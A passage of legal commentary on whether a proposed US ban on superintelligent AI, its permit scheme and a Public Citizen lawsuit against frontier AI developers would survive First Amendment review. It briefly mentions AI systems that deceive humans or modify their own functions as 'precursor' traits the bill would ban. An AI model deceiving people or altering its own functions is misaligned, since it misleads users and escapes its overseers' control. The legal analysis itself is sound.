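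The argument has some force, but a recording preserves particular words or events that a person wants to show to others, while a general-purpose model might be used for almost anything, including tasks with no audience. The developer would have a stronger claim if it could show that Congress wanted to keep the model from telling people certain things.

A ban is also harder to defend because it leaves no lawful version of what it prohibits. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had banned nearly all signs at people's homes, including one that Margaret Gilleo wanted to display against the Gulf War. The Supreme Court assumed that the ban was neutral but struck it down because it closed off almost an entire means of communication. *Ladue* would be a serious obstacle to the superintelligence ban if the ban covered existing chatbots, but a ban on only systems that nobody has yet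 built would take away nothing that people use now.

The definition leaves that open. Today's models already match people at many written and programming tasks, and Reason has argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The words "broad range" and "easily" give developers little guidance, and courts look closely at vague wording in laws that carry a prison term. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A developer facing 20 years in prison would want that assurance written into the definition.

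Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Courts would treat these traits quite differently. Software can modify itself without communicating anything to a person. Help with weapons usually reaches a person as an explanation, so a ban on it is based partly on content, though the government's interest is very strong. The ban on deception would be the hardest to defend, because a model that bluffs at poker or writes an unreliable narrator in a detective story can deceive people, and legislators would need to specify which deceptions the law covers.

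The ban also contains a permit scheme. Developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the new department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could change the threshold over time. *Lakewood* forbids giving an official that kind of total discretion where a permit is closely tied to expression, though a changing threshold makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. The pause has a similar defect, since it ends only when the department finishes its rules, and the sponsors' summary sets no date for that.

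The department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. If a court thought the weights were speech, officials could not seize and delete them without a court decision. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the state could not remove a bookshop's stock from sale before a court had decided, after hearing both sides, that the material was unlawful. The government might keep the weights locked up until the court ruled, which would prevent the danger while allowing a mistake to be reversed.

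Casar has defended mandatory rules by saying that relying on companies' voluntary commitments and risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against letting the AI industry regulate itself, but it does not address the First Amendment objection, because most industries do not sell explanations. It works best for the parts of the bill that resemble ordinary industrial regulation, such as those on training limits, laboratory security and self-modifying systems.

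A narrower ban would be easier to defend than MONITOR or the full Sanders and Casar bill. Reason reports that in November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would regulate a process inside a laboratory but leave people free to publish papers about that process and to use every model already on sale.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

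On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, without waiting for Congress to act. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

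The First Amendment still applies when the plaintiffs are private groups, as they are here, because a court order is government action no matter who asks for it. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), an estate agent had persuaded an Illinois court to stop a neighbourhood group from handing out leaflets that criticised his business methods. The Supreme Court treated the injunction as a prior restraint and overturned it.

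Whether an order against the AI companies would be a prior restraint depends on what it forbade. The Supreme Court's definition in *Alexander* covers orders that forbid communications. An order to stop training larger models would not fit that definition well, since the companies could still offer their current models and say whatever they liked. An order not to release a finished model would fit much better, at least if the court regarded the model or its answers as speech.

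In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court considered an order that stopped a man from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. A trade group said the program contained its trade secrets. The court accepted that the program was speech but held that the order was not a prior restraint, because the trial judge had issued it to protect a trade secret and not because of any message. It applied the test from *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic. Under that test, an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. This is stricter than ordinary intermediate scrutiny but much easier to meet than Stewart's test.

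Public Citizen could use *Bunner* to argue that an order against development would also be neutral. The companies could point out that the DVD order rested on a specific finding that someone had probably stolen a secret. A general law against "unfair" business practices does not mention AI, training runs or catastrophic risk. The judge would have to decide what level of danger is unfair and which models are too advanced, and would then be running a licensing system that no legislature had designed. In the Pentagon Papers case, several justices thought it mattered that Congress had not authorised the government's suit. That concern would be at least as strong if a state judge were asked to stop a national industry with an order that restricted speech.

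The plaintiffs would also need specific evidence. As in a prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act, general warnings from company leaders prove little about a particular model and do not show that the next training run will cause a disaster. Test results for a particular system, or incidents such as the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, would make a stronger case.

The suit could also fail without any ruling on speech. California's unfair competition law generally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter the practice, so Public Citizen could sue on that basis. The judge would then have to consider whether an injunction would be effective, since it would bind the five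 companies but not their foreign competitors or an American company founded later. Under *Nebraska Press*, that is a reason to refuse a prior restraint. Even without the First Amendment, a judge may refuse an injunction that would impose heavy burdens and prevent little harm.
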